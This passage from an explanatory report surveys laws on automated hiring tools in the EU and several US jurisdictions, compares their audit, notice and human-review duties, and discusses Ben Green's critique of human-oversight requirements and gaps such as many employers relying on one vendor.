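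Under Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system sold before the deadline generally has to comply with the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply anyway. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep using it under the old rules. If the vendor then replaces the language model inside it, the employer and vendor may disagree about whether this is a significant design change.

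The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who use AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to help them learn. The people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent, so the change mainly affects other employees, such as a manager who receives a shortlist but is not its official reviewer.

### Hiring rules in the United States

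New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, much like the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no ratio that a tool must reach. An employer can therefore publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

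The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city interprets this narrowly. If a recruiter considers the score along with other things and doesn't give it the most weight, the tool may fall outside the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of 391 employers by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because some used no such tool and others may have concluded that theirs wasn't covered.

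Enforcement has been weak too. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same companies. Applicants who don't know that software assessed them are unlikely to complain, so an agency that waits for complaints will miss most violations.

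Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have spelled out how the state's ban on employment discrimination applies to automated systems. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, much longer than the AI Act's minimum for logs. A court can consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias and how it responded to the results, although the regulations don't require an audit. This gives employers more reason to run a useful test than they have in New York, where they only need to publish one.

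From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require notice before software is used to replace or substantially replace human decisions, and in many cases a right to opt out or appeal. A person counts as involved in the decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who glances at files marked red and clicks "reject" would fail this test. Another California law, effective from September 2026, covers firing decisions made by AI alone, so it does not protect rejected applicants.

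An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. An older Illinois law requires consent before AI analyses a video interview.

Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024. It called for yearly impact assessments, reasons for adverse decisions, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. But the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026 after strong industry objections. The 2024 text isn't a reliable guide to what employers must do now.

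The main rules differ most in whether a person has to look at the decision:

| Rule | Start | Audit or testing | Notice | Human review | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 2018 | No fixed audit | Yes | On request, where automation is allowed | No |
| UK's 2025 Act | February 2026 | No fixed audit | Yes | On request | No |
| EU AI Act, recruitment | December 2027 | Assessment before sale, normally by the provider | Yes | Yes | Optional |
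| New York City | July 2023 | Yearly bias audit | Yes | No | No |
| California's civil rights regulations | October 2025 | Not required, but counts as evidence | No | No | No |
| Illinois's 2026 amendment | January 2026 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Colorado's law as passed in 2024 | Postponed | Yearly impact assessment | Yes | On appeal, where feasible | No |

New York's notice must tell applicants how to ask for an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

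### Do oversight laws make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2021 that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and found that they depended on people to catch the software's mistakes, even though research suggested that people can't reliably do this. In his view, such policies make it easier to adopt systems that would otherwise look too risky, because officials can point to the human overseer. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of the officials who bought the system and the company that built it.

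A law requiring human review might have led Michigan to follow its consultants' advice and have an examiner check each of the fraud software's recommendations. The agency could then have said that people made every fraud finding, but the examiners would probably have approved most of the same mistakes, because the agency's own decision rules caused many of them.

Green proposes to replace this reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for that decision. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would also have to show evidence that they can do what it expects of them. The public or its elected representatives could then examine the justification and evidence and reject the system. The burden of proof would fall on the agency instead of on the people its mistakes affect.

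Reviewers sometimes catch serious errors. When a software fault that nobody could have planned for made some families' risk scores too low in Allegheny County, hotline workers still investigated many of those families. Green's proposal allows for this, because agencies would provide evidence about their reviewers and wouldn't have to remove them. But the county couldn't have known before introducing the software how its workers would respond to that fault. An agency would therefore need to keep testing its reviewers after approval, with planted errors as well as real ones.

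The AI Act is also more specific than many of the policies Green criticised. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require human involvement, but in less detail. The Act explicitly addresses automation bias and makes both vendor and employer responsible for the conditions in which reviewers work. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides and using patterns of disagreement to improve the system. These records would give an organisation some of the evidence Green wants, although override rates alone can't show whether the reviewers were right.

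Green's plan is harder to apply to private employers. A city council can vote on whether its police should use face recognition, but no elected body approves each company's hiring software, and requiring such approval would be slow and expensive. A law could still require large employers to test their recruiters using the software, then publish how often the recruiters corrected wrong outputs and overruled correct ones. Green is right that anyone legally required to have a reviewer should also have to show that the reviewer helps, at least where a mistake can deprive someone of a job or their freedom.

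### What no rule covers

None of these laws limits how many employers may depend on one vendor or requires anyone to count the applicants that vendor's system rejects everywhere they apply. *When hiring algorithms think alike* (2026), by the law firm CMS, notes that existing rules on accountability focus on individual employers. Ten employers could each publish a satisfactory bias audit even if all ten reject the same applicant. New York lets employers rely on audits that pool data from several users of a tool, and pooling hid the disparities between positions in the pymetrics data.

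Discrimination law could apply to a shared vendor if the case against Workday succeeds, but it protects people only on particular grounds, such as race, age or disability. It offers little help to someone rejected by every tool because of an unusual career or a badly formatted CV. The AI Act places duties on the vendor, so one correction could help applicants at every employer that uses the tool. After the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office will also be the sole supervisor for many systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The Office will be able to demand access to these systems, but the duties it enforces don't include keeping employers' decisions independent of each other.

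A modest rule could require large vendors to report what share of repeat applicants they rejected for every position they applied for, along with the share expected if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues calculated both from a vendor's ordinary records. A single employer couldn't do this because it doesn't know where else its applicants applied. A regulator could use the figures to decide where to investigate, though they wouldn't prove unfair treatment and would miss people rejected by different vendors that use the same model.

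The laws also assess software and reviewers separately. Under Article 15, a vendor must declare how accurate its system is, but nobody has to declare how accurate the final decisions are once recruiters have accepted some outputs and changed others. None of these rules requires two safeguards to be independent, so an employer could buy a second tool that runs on the same language model as the first and describe it as an additional check.

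Finally, none of these laws creates a general duty to find everyone else affected by a mistake. An employer that discovers its tool can't read foreign diplomas may have to suspend it, inform the vendor and reconsider the nurse who complained. But it can leave the other nurses' rejections in place unless discrimination law or a court order requires more.
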